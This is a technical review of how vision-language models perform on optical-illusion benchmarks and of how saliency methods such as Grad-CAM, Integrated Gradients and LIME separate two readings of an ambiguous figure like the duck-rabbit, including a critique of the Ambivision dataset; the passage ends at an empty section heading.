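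For the Ebbinghaus figure, the program isolates the two circles, mirrors one half of the picture and lays it over the other. If the circles differ in size, a ring appears at the edge. In the Poggendorff figure, a diagonal line passes behind a bar and its two ends look misaligned. The program fits a straight line to one end and extends it across the bar, so the model only has to check whether it meets the other end. The competition prohibited programs that measure the answer directly. Zha and colleagues argue that theirs complies because the model makes the final judgement, but by then the program has done much of the comparison, so the 90.48% score measures the program and the model together.

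On the official test, a basic version scored 56.67%, a version with highlighted regions and reference lines scored 73.10%, and the final version, which added the special prompts and voting, scored 90.48%. Voting added only 3.4 points in a preliminary test on a smaller set, so most of the final 17-point gain probably came from the prompts. A better model may also have contributed, because the team switched from GLM-4.6V to Claude during development and does not state which model each version used.

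Some of the prompts favour one answer. The Müller-Lyer prompt includes an instruction to answer "not equal" only if the difference is "truly dramatic". This helps with original figures, where the lines are equal, but hurts with altered ones, where they differ. The final system scored 98.57% on originals and 82.38% on altered images.

#### Whether the labels explain the difference

Zha and colleagues also annotated 63 of the test images by hand, and the system scored 98.41% (62 out of 63) on them. If its true accuracy were 90.48%, it would score at least this high in only about one in 70 such samples. One possible explanation is that some of the official labels are wrong.

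Suppose that a share $e$ of the official labels is wrong, regardless of whether the system finds the image easy, and that the system's true accuracy is $a$. Its measured score is then

$$a(1-e)+(1-a)e=a-e(2a-1)$$

If the system's true accuracy were 98.41%, about 8% of the labels would have to be wrong for it to score 90.48%. The basic version scored 77.77% on the 63 images, so with 8% of the labels wrong it should have scored about 73% on the official test. It scored 56.67%, so random label errors cannot explain the whole pattern. The 63 images may have been easier than the rest or included more originals. The team also used them to compare versions of the system, which tends to inflate the final score. Scoring the same 63 answers against both sets of labels would show how much the labels matter, but Zha and colleagues do not report this comparison.

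The small set is also a weak basis for comparing methods. Claude reportedly scored 62.75% on it without any help and 74.51% after general image enhancement. Those percentages match whole numbers of correct answers out of 51 images but not out of 63, so the full system and the simpler methods were apparently tested on different sets.

Even the competition's ranking is unclear, because two teams report finishing second. Zha and colleagues report a score 0.47% behind the winner's. Guo and colleagues print a ranking that puts them second with 69.05%, behind a winner with 71.67%, and the DataCV Workshop's list of papers gives Guo and colleagues' paper a silver medal for the first task. The two rankings may come from different rounds, in which case their scores should not be compared.

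#### A filter for hidden images

A simple filter can help models recognise a picture hidden inside another. In *Illusory VQA*, Rostamkhani, Ansari and colleagues (2024) used an image generator to blend digits, clothing and animals into unrelated scenes, then blurred the pictures and turned them grey. The filter raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the hidden animals from 34.89% to 83.99%, and BLIP-2's from 32.64% to 93.73%. It did not help LLaVA-1.5 on the hidden digits, where accuracy stayed at 9.02%.

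Rostamkhani and colleagues report that BLIP-2 with the filter outperformed people, who scored 93.03%, by 0.7 points. That difference is less than one picture per person, since each person saw about 110 of the animal pictures. Only three people took part for each dataset, and they saw the pictures without the filter.

The improvement shows that these models could recognise the animals, and that fine detail from the surrounding scene had interfered. People do something similar when they shrink the picture to find the hidden figure. The filter weakens one reading of the image, which suits a test that accepts only the hidden object as correct but could lower the score if the question were about the landscape. In *Now You See the Hate*, Chen and Soydaner (2026) later used these datasets, and others with hidden text and hateful content, to test a method that uses several views of an image.

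### Why a model gets an answer wrong

An error can come from weak vision, a tendency to report illusions, the wording of the question or a wrong label. In *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer*, Wang and Wang (2026) describe failures that look like weak vision but may have another cause. Their March 2026 DataCV entry let Gemini 3 Flash (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in some runs) draw lines on an image, crop it and place the crops side by side. Each step produced a new image and kept the earlier ones, so the model could return to any of them. The paper describes the system's accuracy as stable between the validation and test images but gives no accuracy figures.

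For the Hering figure, the model usually drew a straight reference line in the right place and enlarged the region around it. In the enlarged picture, the tested line clearly curved away from the reference line, but the model often still answered that it was straight. Wang and Wang interpret this as a failure to draw the right conclusion from visible evidence. That is plausible, but placing the reference line only required finding the right height, so it doesn't prove that the model could see the gap between the lines. A tester could check by cropping the picture until nothing identifies it as a Hering figure and asking the model whether the lines separate.

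Without the tools, models were almost always right on original illusions but scored far below chance on altered ones. Wang and Wang attribute this pattern to training data in which nearly every picture that looks like an illusion is one, but they did not test the explanation by changing the data.

In another case, the tools returned two grey values one step apart on a scale of 256, and the model called them "effectively the same". Wang and Wang treat this as an error. But they also found that image compression can shift the colour of a uniform region by several steps, so a one-step difference may not have been in the original drawing. Compression can also leave a grey fringe between two coloured regions, which a model may report as a real boundary. The fringe is in the file, although whoever wrote the answer key never drew it. An answer key should specify the smallest difference that counts,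 and its labels should be checked against the compressed file that the model receives.

The following checks help to tell the causes apart.

| Possible cause | Check | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Weak vision | Show the same difference without the illusion | The model still misses it |
| Habit of announcing an illusion | Score originals and altered images separately | High accuracy on originals, below chance on altered images |
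| Wording | Ask separately what is there and how it looks | The answer changes with the question |
| Wrong label | Have several people judge the disputed images again | They agree with the model |

An error can have more than one of these causes. A model with poor vision may default to the usual answer because it detects too little in the image to contradict that answer, and it would then fail the first two checks.

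### Whether a human-like error is a fault

Researchers also disagree about whether a model should make the same errors that people make. Guo and colleagues want a model to identify what is really in the picture despite its misleading appearance. That is the right standard for a model used to inspect parts or guide a robot, where reporting two equal parts as unequal is a fault even if many people would make the same mistake.

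Zhang and colleagues took the opposite view in their GVIL benchmark, which counts agreement with human perception as a success. A model of human vision should see the Müller-Lyer lines as unequal, because people reliably do. A designer who wants to know whether viewers will misread a chart would also need a model that makes the same mistakes they do. Rostamkhani and colleagues also want models to see more as people do, but their images of hidden animals test something people do well.

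Wang and Wang doubt that the models' errors are human-like. They argue that human illusions arise from particular mechanisms in early vision, which a network that processes an image in patches does not obviously share. This argument is not decisive, because networks trained only on images have produced illusion-like responses without having those mechanisms built in. Their other argument, that people can be fooled in either direction while the models err in only one, is stronger, and the DataCV scores support it. A person fooled by an original Müller-Lyer figure would call the equal lines unequal and lose points. The models did best on the originals and failed on altered figures, where the difference is obvious to people.

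Part of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "human-like". The annotators of IllusionReasoning misread its photographs at first glance, while the people who took VIA-Bench were usually right. A model that resembled people in both respects would report the illusion when asked how a picture looks and the truth when asked what it shows. Claude Sonnet 5.5 largely did this in Watanabe's test. A benchmark that accepts one answer per picture can reward only one of these abilities. A benchmark with a question for each, as in the study by Shinozaki and colleagues, could report two scores, and users could choose the one that fits their purpose.

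## Testing whether a heat map can tell two readings apart

A benchmark score records which answer a model gave but not what in the picture led to it, so researchers usually look for that with heat maps. A classifier's maps for "duck" and "rabbit" may match or differ, and how to interpret either result depends on how the method makes the maps.

### How three methods make a map

Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients both use gradients. A gradient is the rate at which a model's score changes when one of the numbers feeding into it changes slightly. LIME needs only the model's outputs.

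#### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed their method for convolutional networks, which pass an image through successive layers of small filters. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high where the filter's pattern appears. Grad-CAM normally uses the last of these layers, whose features are closest to whole objects and still have a position in the picture. The steps are:

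1. Choose a label and take its score before the network converts scores to probabilities.
2. Compute the gradient of that score with respect to every cell of every feature map.
3. Average the gradients within each feature map, which gives that map a weight.
4. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add the results cell by cell, and set negative totals to zero.
5. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image.

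For label $c$, feature maps $A^k$ and $Z$ cells per map, the weights and the final map are

$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k},\qquad L^c=\max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Step 4 drops negative values because they probably mark regions that belong to other labels. The grid is coarse (14 by 14 cells in the classifier VGG-16), so the beak in a small drawing may occupy just a few cells. The score can also be for a word in a caption or an answer. If a vision-language model's image encoder has feature maps of this kind, a tester can make a map for the word "duck" in the model's output.

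#### Integrated Gradients

A single gradient describes only the effect of a tiny change. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, instead add up gradients along a path from a baseline, an image that carries no information, to the actual image:

1. Choose a baseline $x'$, such as a black image.
2. Make a series of images that change in equal steps from the baseline to the actual image $x$.
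3. Compute the gradient of the label's score with respect to each pixel in every image of the series.
4. Average each pixel's gradients and multiply by the difference between its actual value and its baseline value.

With infinitely many steps, pixel $i$ gets

$$IG_i(x)=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial f(x'+\alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

According to *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019), 20 to 300 steps are enough to approximate the integral within 5%. The pixel values add up to the difference between the score for the image and the score for the baseline, a property called completeness, which *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) writes as

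$$\sum_i IG_i(x)=f(x)-f(x')$$

The usual black baseline fails for a duck-rabbit drawn in black ink. A black stroke has the same value in the image as in the baseline, so $x_i-x_i'$ is zero and the stroke gets no credit for either animal. A white baseline fixes this but gives the blank paper no credit, so the duck and rabbit maps both lie entirely on the same strokes.

Completeness also limits what a comparison can show. Suppose the classifier scores the drawing 0.50 for "duck" and 0.45 for "rabbit", and scores a blank page near zero for both. The duck map then adds up to about 0.50 and the rabbit map to about 0.45. Subtracting one from the other leaves a map that adds up to about 0.05, which could come from tiny values everywhere or from large positive and negative values that cancel out. The total therefore can't show whether the two labels depend on different strokes.

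#### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME as a way to explain any classifier by fitting a simpler model to its behaviour near one input. For an image, it usually works on segments, which are patches of neighbouring pixels:

1. Divide the image into segments.
2. Make many copies of the image, each with a random selection of segments hidden.
3. Record the probability that the classifier gives the label for each copy.
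4. Fit a linear formula that predicts this probability from the visible segments, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original.
5. Colour each segment according to its coefficient in the formula.

The fit chooses the coefficients $w$ that minimise

$$\sum_z \pi(z)\Big(f_c(z)-w_0-\sum_j w_j z_j\Big)^2$$

where $z_j$ is 1 if segment $j$ is visible in copy $z$ and 0 if it is hidden, and $\pi(z)$ is the weight of the copy. LIME also keeps the formula sparse, with only a few coefficients that are not zero.

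If hiding the segment with the beak, which is also the ears, always lowers the probabilities of "duck" and "rabbit" by 0.4 each, the segment has a coefficient of 0.4 in both maps. A difference between two LIME maps may also not come from the labels, because LIME hides segments at random in its copies of the image, and two runs for the same label can disagree. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook such sources of uncertainty.

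### Why the maps for "duck" and "rabbit" can coincide

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that a user can know which part of an image a network uses without knowing what the network does with it. She shows two attention maps for one photograph that look essentially the same, though one is presented as evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". She also criticises researchers for showing maps only for the correct label, since a reader who sees only the husky map will probably find it convincing.

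One photograph shows that such a coincidence can happen, but not how often. Rudin expects it to be common because these maps tend to highlight edges, whatever the label. The problem is harder to avoid with the duck-rabbit, because the same lines form both the duck and the rabbit.

A small Grad-CAM calculation, using an image of four cells and a network with two features, shows how the difference between the labels disappears. Feature 1 responds to beaks and has the values (4, 2, 0, 0). Feature 2 responds to long ears and has the values (2, 1, 0, 0). The strokes that serve as both beak and ears lie in the first two cells. The score for "duck" is the sum of feature 1, which is 6, and the score for "rabbit" is the sum of feature 2, which is 3. The gradient of each score is therefore 1 for the feature it sums and 0 for the other.

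| Step | Duck | Rabbit |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of features 1 and 2 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| Grad-CAM map | (4, 2, 0, 0) | (2, 1, 0, 0) |
| Map divided by its largest value | (1, 0.5, 0, 0) | (1, 0.5, 0, 0) |
| Original map minus the other label's, negatives set to zero | (2, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) |

Software normally scales each map before displaying it, so the duck and rabbit maps would look identical to a user. Subtracting one map from the other before scaling does not help much. Duck minus rabbit marks the same two cells in the same proportion, and rabbit minus duck is blank, even though the network does use the ears as evidence for "rabbit".

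If the network counted feature 2 twice in the rabbit score, the two scores would tie at 6. The two maps would then be identical even before scaling, and subtracting one from the other would leave zero everywhere.

The network in this example distinguishes beaks from ears because it has a separate feature for each. Grad-CAM loses the distinction in step 4, when it adds the features at each location. A user would have to see which features were active, or get an explanation in terms of named properties, to learn why the network answered "duck".

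### What a coincidence proves

Both maps in the example are correct about location, since the network used the first two cells for each label and ignored the others. They are faithful in that limited sense but uninformative. Rudin also distinguishes inaccurate explanations from uninformative ones. She objects that explanations often misrepresent the model, and her further objection, the husky and flute argument, applies even when the explanation is accurate.

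Matching maps for the two readings therefore do not prove the method wrong. But a method that ignored the label and only traced the strokes would also produce matching maps, and it would produce the same map for "horse". A tester cannot tell from the two maps alone whether the method used the label.

The argument also doesn't prove that maps for the duck-rabbit must coincide. Both animals share the outline, but a model may weight parts of it differently for each animal. In the red-circle experiment of Takatsuki and colleagues, the spots that favoured each animal were at opposite ends of the head. A faithful map for a model like that might well differ between the labels. A tester can measure whether the two readings depend on the same pixels in each model.

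### How often maps for different labels coincide

#### Guided Backpropagation

Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks*, studied Guided Backpropagation, which traces gradients back to individual pixels, discarding negative values along the way. Selvaraju and colleagues had already reported that its maps for "cat" and "dog" were nearly identical for a photograph containing both animals. Gu and Tresp used a version of VGG-16 trained further on photographs that can contain several labelled objects. For each photograph with more than one label, they made a map for every correct label and compared the maps in pairs.

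They first labeled each pixel in a map by whether its value was positive, and calculated the share of pixels on which two maps agreed. The share was close to 100% for all pairs. This measure counts pixels that are blank in both maps as agreement, so it can be high for maps that have little in common. If two maps marked separate 5% areas of the image, they would still agree on 90% of the pixels.

Before scaling, the gap between the two maps' averages ranged from almost nothing to 80% of the larger average, and the usual scaling had hidden it. Gu and Tresp conclude that the maps contain information about the label. But a difference in averages does not show that the maps highlight different places. In the four-cell example, the duck and rabbit maps have averages of 1.5 and 0.75, a gap of 50%, yet each cell has the same share of the total in both maps.

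Gu and Tresp bring out differences in location by dividing each map by its total, separately for each colour channel, then subtracting one map from the other and keeping the positive part. They present the result as explaining why one label scored higher than another, whereas an ordinary map explains where a single score came from. For a photograph of a vulture, their map marked the bird's head. After tiny changes to the image made the network classify it as a kite, the map marked the wings. A user would want this kind of contrast for the duck-rabbit. In the four-cell example, though, dividing by the totals makes the two maps equal, so subtracting either from the other leaves a blank map.

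#### The overlap test in CASE

Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, tested Grad-CAM itself, four related methods and a new one of their own. They took photographs that a classifier had labelled correctly and made one map for its most probable label and another for the runner-up. They then measured the overlap between the top 5% of pixels in each map:

$$F=\frac{|T_1\cap T_2|}{k}$$

Here $T_1$ and $T_2$ are the two sets of top pixels and $k$ is the number of pixels in each. Two random sets would overlap by about 5%. A method passed if its median overlap was significantly below 50%, a lenient standard. The table gives the results for classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The team tested DenseNet at two of its layers.

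| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet, last convolution | DenseNet, last normalisation layer | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Grad-CAM++ | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| LayerCAM | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Ablation-CAM | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Score-CAM | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| CASE | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

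Grad-CAM passed only on DenseNet, and only with one of the two layers the team tried. A tester should therefore choose the layer in advance, because the choice can change the result for the same classifier.

A fail means only that the test could not show a median overlap below 50%, so the maps need not have been identical. A method with a typical overlap of 45% could still pass. Some of the overlap was probably correct, because the two most probable labels for a photograph of one dog are often two breeds, and the evidence for both is the same dog. The pass and fail results combine such pairs with pairs of unrelated labels, so they cannot show how much of the overlap is a fault of the methods.

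CASE, the method that passed everywhere, changes the gradients before making a map. It takes the gradient $\gamma_u$ of the chosen label and removes the part that points in the same direction as $\bar\gamma$, the average gradient of the three labels that the classifier most often confuses with it:

$$\gamma_u^{\perp}=\gamma_u-\frac{\langle\gamma_u,\bar\gamma\rangle}{\|\bar\gamma\|^2}\,\bar\gamma$$

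The published formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero. Removing the common part of the gradients helps when two labels share features. It would not help in the four-cell example, even if the other animal were the only label compared, because "duck" uses only feature 1 and "rabbit" only feature 2. Their gradients therefore have no common part, and CASE returns the same maps as Grad-CAM.

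Williamson and colleagues also measured how far the classifier's confidence fell when they covered the top 5% of pixels. On VGG, the average drop was 13.2 percentage points with CASE, 14.7 with Score-CAM and 15.4 with LayerCAM, although CASE was better at separating the labels. (The paper's text lists Grad-CAM++ among the methods with larger drops, but its table gives a smaller drop of 10.2 points.) Their explanation is that evidence shared by several labels can matter more to the score than evidence specific to one. A tester who picks the method with the largest drop may therefore pick one that is worse at telling readings apart.

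#### Sorting pairs of labels by their evidence

Mummani, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2024) ask in *Peter Parker or Spiderman?* whether two labels depend on the same part of an image or on separate parts. Their method scores pixels with Integrated Gradients, averages the scores within each segment, and blacks out segments in order of importance.

Two labels with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ count as separate if there are two regions $S_1$ and $S_2$ that do not overlap, such that blacking out $S_1$ gives

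$$p_1(S_1)\le\delta p_1\quad\text{and}\quad p_2(S_1)\ge(1-\delta)p_2$$

and blacking out $S_2$ does the reverse. With $\delta=0.2$, each region must remove at least 80% of its own label's probability and leave at least 80% of the other's. Labels count as shared if they are not separate and blacking out some region removes at least 80% of both.

In one photograph, VGG-16 scored "baseball" at 0.513 and "ballplayer" at 0.484. Blacking out 19 segments lowered "baseball" to 0.098 and raised "ballplayer" to 0.797. Blacking out a second set had the reverse effect, so the labels were separate. In a photograph of a dog, blacking out nine segments reduced "Rhodesian ridgeback" from 0.628 to 0.001 and "Labrador retriever" from 0.160 to 0.014, and the method classed these labels as shared.

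Anyone with the model can check a claim that two labels are separate by blacking out the two regions. It is harder to verify that the labels are shared, because that means showing that no separating regions exist. An image divided into 30 segments has about a billion possible selections of segments, so Mummani and colleagues rely on a shortcut. The definition of shared labels also requires a region whose removal eliminates both labels, but this adds little because blacking out the whole image would usually do that. A tester should therefore report how small the shared region is.

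The paper demonstrates the method on selected examples and gives no overall success rate. The method works poorly for labels with very low probabilities, and in one case it found separate evidence for a moving van in a picture without one. It could also fail on line drawings, because if the segmentation program puts the animal's whole head in one segment, no selection of segments can separate the beak from the mouth. With finer segments, the method would be a good way to check whether a model's "duck" and "rabbit" depend on the same strokes, which is an assumption behind the argument about coinciding maps.

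### A method that separates two labels in one scene

Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, show that a map can depend strongly on the label. Their method, SEAMS, looks for the smallest part of an image that is enough to preserve a label's probability. It keeps the pixels selected by a mask and replaces the rest with a mixture of blurred and heavily distorted copies of the same image. Over 2,000 steps, it adjusts the mask to reduce

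$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p_c(\tilde x)-p_c(x))^2\big]+\lambda\alpha$$

where $p_c(x)$ is the label's original probability, $p_c(\tilde x)$ is its probability for the partly replaced image, $\alpha$ is roughly the share of the image that the mask keeps, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for keeping more.

For a photograph of a sundae, the classifier gave "ice cream" a score of 0.47 and "chocolate sauce" 0.44. The ice cream mask kept about 1.6% of the image, mostly on the white scoop, and the chocolate sauce mask kept about 1.4%, mostly on the brown drizzle. This example shows that heat maps for different labels can differ on the same image.

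This example does not answer the argument about the duck-rabbit, because the scoop and the sauce are different things in different places, so a method can separate them by location alone. It is also only one image, and Selvaraju and colleagues had already published maps that separated a cat from a dog in the same way.

SEAMS might also need a different target for an evenly balanced figure, because the squared difference penalises a rise in probability as much as an equal fall. If a duck-rabbit starts with the probability of "duck" at 0.5, a mask that isolates the duck and raises the probability to 0.95 incurs the same penalty as one that lowers it to 0.05. A mask that keeps the probability near 0.5 would incur a smaller penalty than either. To find what makes the picture a duck, a tester could instead look for the smallest region that raises the probability of "duck".

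### A procedure for testing a method

#### Make both maps, and one for a wrong label

The tester makes the duck and rabbit maps with the same settings, including layer and baseline, saves the original values, and displays both maps on one colour scale. A third map for "horse" shows what the method does with a label that the image does not support. If all three maps look alike, the method probably marks the strokes regardless of the label.

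Methods with a random component need several runs per label. When Trędowicz and colleagues repeated SEAMS for the same label on the same network, two masks shared only about 60% of their combined area. A duck map and a rabbit map with the same overlap differ no more than two duck maps would.

#### Measure the overlap

The overlap formula from CASE also works for the duck-rabbit, but comparing the top 5% of image pixels can be misleading for a line drawing. If the strokes cover 5% of the page and the heat maps give credit only to strokes, the top 5% is the whole drawing for both labels, so the overlap is 100% however the heat maps rank the strokes. A better choice would be, for example, the top fifth of the stroke pixels, where the overlap expected by chance is 20%.

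#### Use a picture with both animals side by side

A control image with a duck on the left and a rabbit on the right separates the evidence for the two labels. A method that responds to the label should mark the duck for "duck" and the rabbit for "rabbit". The tester can count how often the highest point of the map falls on the correct animal across many images. The animals should be drawn in the same style as the ambiguous figure and swap sides in half of the images. The tester should first check that removing each animal lowers the probability of its label, because the model's output may depend on only one of them.

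#### Randomise the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's learned weights with random ones and found that some methods still produced the same maps. Such maps cannot explain what the network learned. SEAMS does much better on this test. Across 100 images, its masks for the trained and randomised networks overlapped on only about 4% of the total area they covered.

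This test shows whether a map depends on the model, but not whether the map is correct. To test correctness, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, built image sets in which they knew what a successful classifier had to use. They randomly gave each bird photograph one of two labels, then altered the photographs that had one of the labels, for example by adding a watermark. A classifier could score well only by using the alteration, so in a correct map nearly all the attribution should fall on the altered region. None of the five methods they tested, including Grad-CAM and LIME, consistently produced such a map.

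The next table shows how to interpret the results so far.

| Duck and rabbit maps for the ambiguous figure | Maps for the side-by-side picture | Maps after randomising the model | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coincide | Each on its own animal | Change | The labels share evidence, and the maps are uninformative but may be faithful |
| Coincide | Coincide | Change | The method responds to the model but hardly to the label |
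| Coincide | Coincide | Stay the same | The method traces the picture |
| Differ | Each on its own animal | Change | The maps may explain the choice, and a deletion test can check this |

#### Delete what the maps mark

If the duck map is right, erasing the area it marks should lower the probability of "duck" relative to that of "rabbit". The tester should record both probabilities, because a fall in the "duck" probability doesn't by itself show that the area favoured the duck. For example, if the probabilities start at 0.50 for "duck" and 0.45 for "rabbit" and change to 0.10 and 0.80, the erased area favoured the duck. If they instead change to 0.10 and 0.09, their ratio is unchanged, so the area supported both animals equally.

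The result also depends on what replaces the erased pixels. Trędowicz and colleagues note that filling the gaps with a constant value can create images unlike those the model was trained on, so a drop may be caused by the strange image and not the missing evidence. White is a reasonable choice for a drawing on white paper because it only removes the strokes. For other images, a test called ROAD fills the gaps with values estimated from the surrounding pixels.

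One weakness of ROAD is that it can reconstruct much of a picture from scattered pixels. When Trędowicz and colleagues kept a random 10% of the pixels and let ROAD fill in the rest, one classifier gave the correct label an average probability of 51.6%. The average was 28.3% when they kept the 10% that Integrated Gradients ranked highest. A tester should therefore compare each marked area with random areas of the same size and shape.

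Another option is to replace the marked pixels with those of a matched picture. In *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals*, Eckstein, Jefferis and colleagues (2021) generate a version of each image that the classifier assigns to another class, and use it in place of the blank baseline in Integrated Gradients. They then copy the marked pixels from the original into the new version and measure how far the classifier's answer moves back toward the original class. For the duck-rabbit, the matched picture could be an edited copy in which viewers see only the rabbit. If copying a small area of the original into it makes the classifier answer "duck" again, that is good evidence that the classifier needs that area to see a duck.

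A deletion that has no effect is weaker evidence. Zhou and colleagues point out that when either of two features is enough for an answer, removing one changes nothing, so that feature wrongly appears useless. A classifier might recognise the duck from the tip of the beak alone or from the curve of the head alone. The tester should erase each area, then both together, and reject the map only if the classifier still answers "duck" with both erased.

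## The Ambivision dataset and its case against explanation methods

Newen and colleagues claim that marking pixels is not enough to explain why a model chose one reading of an ambiguous image, and that explanations should use concepts such as the direction an animal is looking. They built the Ambivision dataset to support this claim, ran five explanation methods on its images, and trained classifiers with and without marks showing the animals' eyes or gaze. The images and annotations are useful in their own right, but the case against explanation methods depends on a few selected examples, and the training results have a simpler explanation than the one Newen and colleagues give.

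### Making the images

Newen and colleagues used ChatGPT-4 and ChatGPT-4o to generate pictures of animals hidden inside other animals. They got just over 200 usable pictures from roughly 30,000 prompts. Only 41 are in colour, because convincing colour illusions were harder to produce.

ChatGPT also wrote part of the prompts. In an example from Newen's doctoral dissertation, *Uncertainty Quantification for Interpretable and Reliable Machine Learning* (2025), the typed request was only for a black-and-white fusion of a tiger and a falcon. ChatGPT expanded this into a longer prompt for a picture that looks like a crouching tiger from one angle and a swooping falcon from another. Anyone who repeats the procedure with a newer version of ChatGPT will therefore get different prompts as well as different pictures.

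The team also drew on Gestalt principles, which describe how people group the parts of a picture into wholes. Their example is proximity, the tendency to see things close together as belonging together. The one prompt they published mentions no Gestalt principle, so it is hard to tell how much the principles shaped the images.

Some animals repeatedly appeared in the same pose. Owls nearly always looked straight at the viewer until the team asked for flying owls. The team requested varied poses and degrees of realism for all the animals, so that a classifier could not recognise an animal from a typical pose or position. Plots of eye positions for birds and for all the animals together show a wide spread, with somewhat more eyes near the centre.

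Newen and colleagues kept an image for their evaluation only if the two animals differed in eye position, gaze direction or both. They set aside the rest, along with pictures of three or more animals and pictures that mixed animals and people. They promise to provide the excluded images in a separate folder, which would be useful for testing whether a result depends on the selection rule.

### What the annotations record

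The annotations give each animal's name, a box around it, the position of its eye and the direction of its head. If both eyes are visible, the position is that of the right eye. With eye position $e=(e_x,e_y)$ and head direction $d=(d_x,d_y)$, the gaze is

$$g=e+\alpha d$$

Here $d$ has length 1, and $\alpha$ is a constant that depends on the image size and makes the arrow long enough to see. The arrow starts at the eye and ends at $g$. If the eye is at (400, 300), the head direction $d$ is (0.8, 0.6) and $\alpha$ is 100, the arrow ends at (480, 360). The exception is an animal that looks straight out of the picture, for which $d=(0,0)$ and the arrow has no length. The paper does not explain what the team drew in such cases.

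This notation works well for the duck-rabbit. The two animals share one eye, so $e$ is the same for both, but $d$ is roughly (−1, 0) for the duck and (1, 0) for the rabbit. Many Ambivision images are different. In one picture, a lion and an eagle face the same direction, and only the positions of their eyes distinguish them. When two animals have separate eyes, their heads are usually in different places too, so a heat map could separate them by location alone. The argument that both readings share the same pixels applies less well to these images than to the duck-rabbit that inspired them.

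### What the explanation methods returned

#### The two heat map methods

Newen and colleagues first tested Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients, which both produce heat maps. When Grad-CAM was applied to an image combining a fox and a bear, the map for each animal covered parts of the other. For an image of a bear and a rabbit, Integrated Gradients produced very similar maps for the two labels. Both marked the area of the bear's face, and the map for "bear" also clearly marked the rabbit's head.

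The team presents these maps as failures of the methods, but also writes that the model had trouble telling the animals apart. If the model used the rabbit's head as evidence for "bear", a map that marks the head is faithful. This could easily happen when the rabbit is inside the bear's body, since the pixels of its head are also pixels of the bear. The team could have checked this by erasing the head and measuring whether the probability of "bear" fell, but it doesn't report doing so.

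#### PIP-Net

PIP-Net, which Nauta and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a classifier that supplies its own explanations. It learns prototypes, small visual patterns that recur across the training images, and it recognises a class by the prototypes it finds. It classifies and explains an image as follows:

1. Divide the image into a grid of patches and score how well each patch matches each prototype.
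2. For each prototype, keep the best score found anywhere in the image.
3. Multiply each of these scores by a weight that links the prototype to the class, and add up the results.
4. Draw boxes around the patches that contributed, and show patches from other images that match the same prototypes.

The score for class $c$ is

$$s_c=\sum_p w_{p,c}\,\max_{i,j} z_{p,i,j}$$

where $z_{p,i,j}$ is the match between prototype $p$ and the patch in row $i$ and column $j$, and $w_{p,c}$ is the weight. No weight is negative, and most are zero, which keeps the list of relevant patches short. Nobody has to name the patterns in advance. During training, PIP-Net receives two altered copies of each image and learns to assign matching patches to the same prototype.

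Newen and colleagues show how it explained the label "eagle" for a picture of an eagle and a cheetah. The boxes covered both the eagle's feathers and the cheetah's fur, which the team had made to look alike. The matching patches came from several kinds of animal, and one included a tiger's eyes. The team contrasts this with people, who think in concepts and mentally draw a boundary between the two animals.

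This example arguably supports PIP-Net. Because PIP-Net calculates the class score from its prototypes, a box on the cheetah's fur means the fur added to the score for "eagle". (The box is only approximate, since a patch's score also depends on nearby pixels.) The explanation therefore seems to reflect a real confusion in the model, and it lets a user see that the answer relied on a texture the two animals share.

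#### ACE

Ghorbani and colleagues published ACE in 2019 as a way to find concepts in a classifier that has already been trained. Earlier concept-based methods needed people to supply examples of each concept, whereas ACE looks for its own:

1. Collect images of one class and cut each into segments of several sizes.
2. Enlarge each segment to the size of a full image, pass it through the classifier and record the activity in one layer.
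3. Group segments that produce similar activity, and discard those that fit no group well.
4. Score each group by how much a shift in activity towards it would raise the probability of the class.

ACE returns the highest-scoring groups, and the user has to decide what the segments in each have in common.

Newen and colleagues show three of its results for the "bird" class. They find nothing useful in the first. The second picks out dots on the wings, which they dismiss because not all birds have such dots. The third may show wings but also includes something meaningless at the bottom of the image. None corresponds to the eyes or gaze direction.

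Dots on the wings are a poor definition of a bird, but if the classifier used them, as it may have, ACE should report them. ACE also found no concept of gaze direction. Newen and colleagues argue that it cannot find one because it starts by grouping pixels into segments, and they extend this criticism to other automatic methods that they did not run. But the classifier may have ignored gaze. Training on ImageNet normally includes mirrored copies of the photographs, which teaches a network to give an animal the same label whichever way it faces, so a method that found no concept of direction in such a network could be right.

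#### A case where the model had a gaze cue

A fair test of whether an explanation method misses gaze needs a classifier known to use gaze. The team had something close to this, a classifier trained on images with gaze arrows drawn in. They applied LIME to this network and to one trained without arrows, using a picture of a badger and a pigeon. For the network trained with arrows, LIME marked the arrow along with ordinary features of the badger. For the other network, it marked more of the area that the two animals share and did not mark the eyes.

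LIME, a method that highlights image regions, did find the gaze cue when the cue was in the picture and the model had learned to use it. But that cue was an arrow, a visible object, so the result does not show that LIME could reveal a gaze direction that nobody had drawn.

#### Measuring the failures

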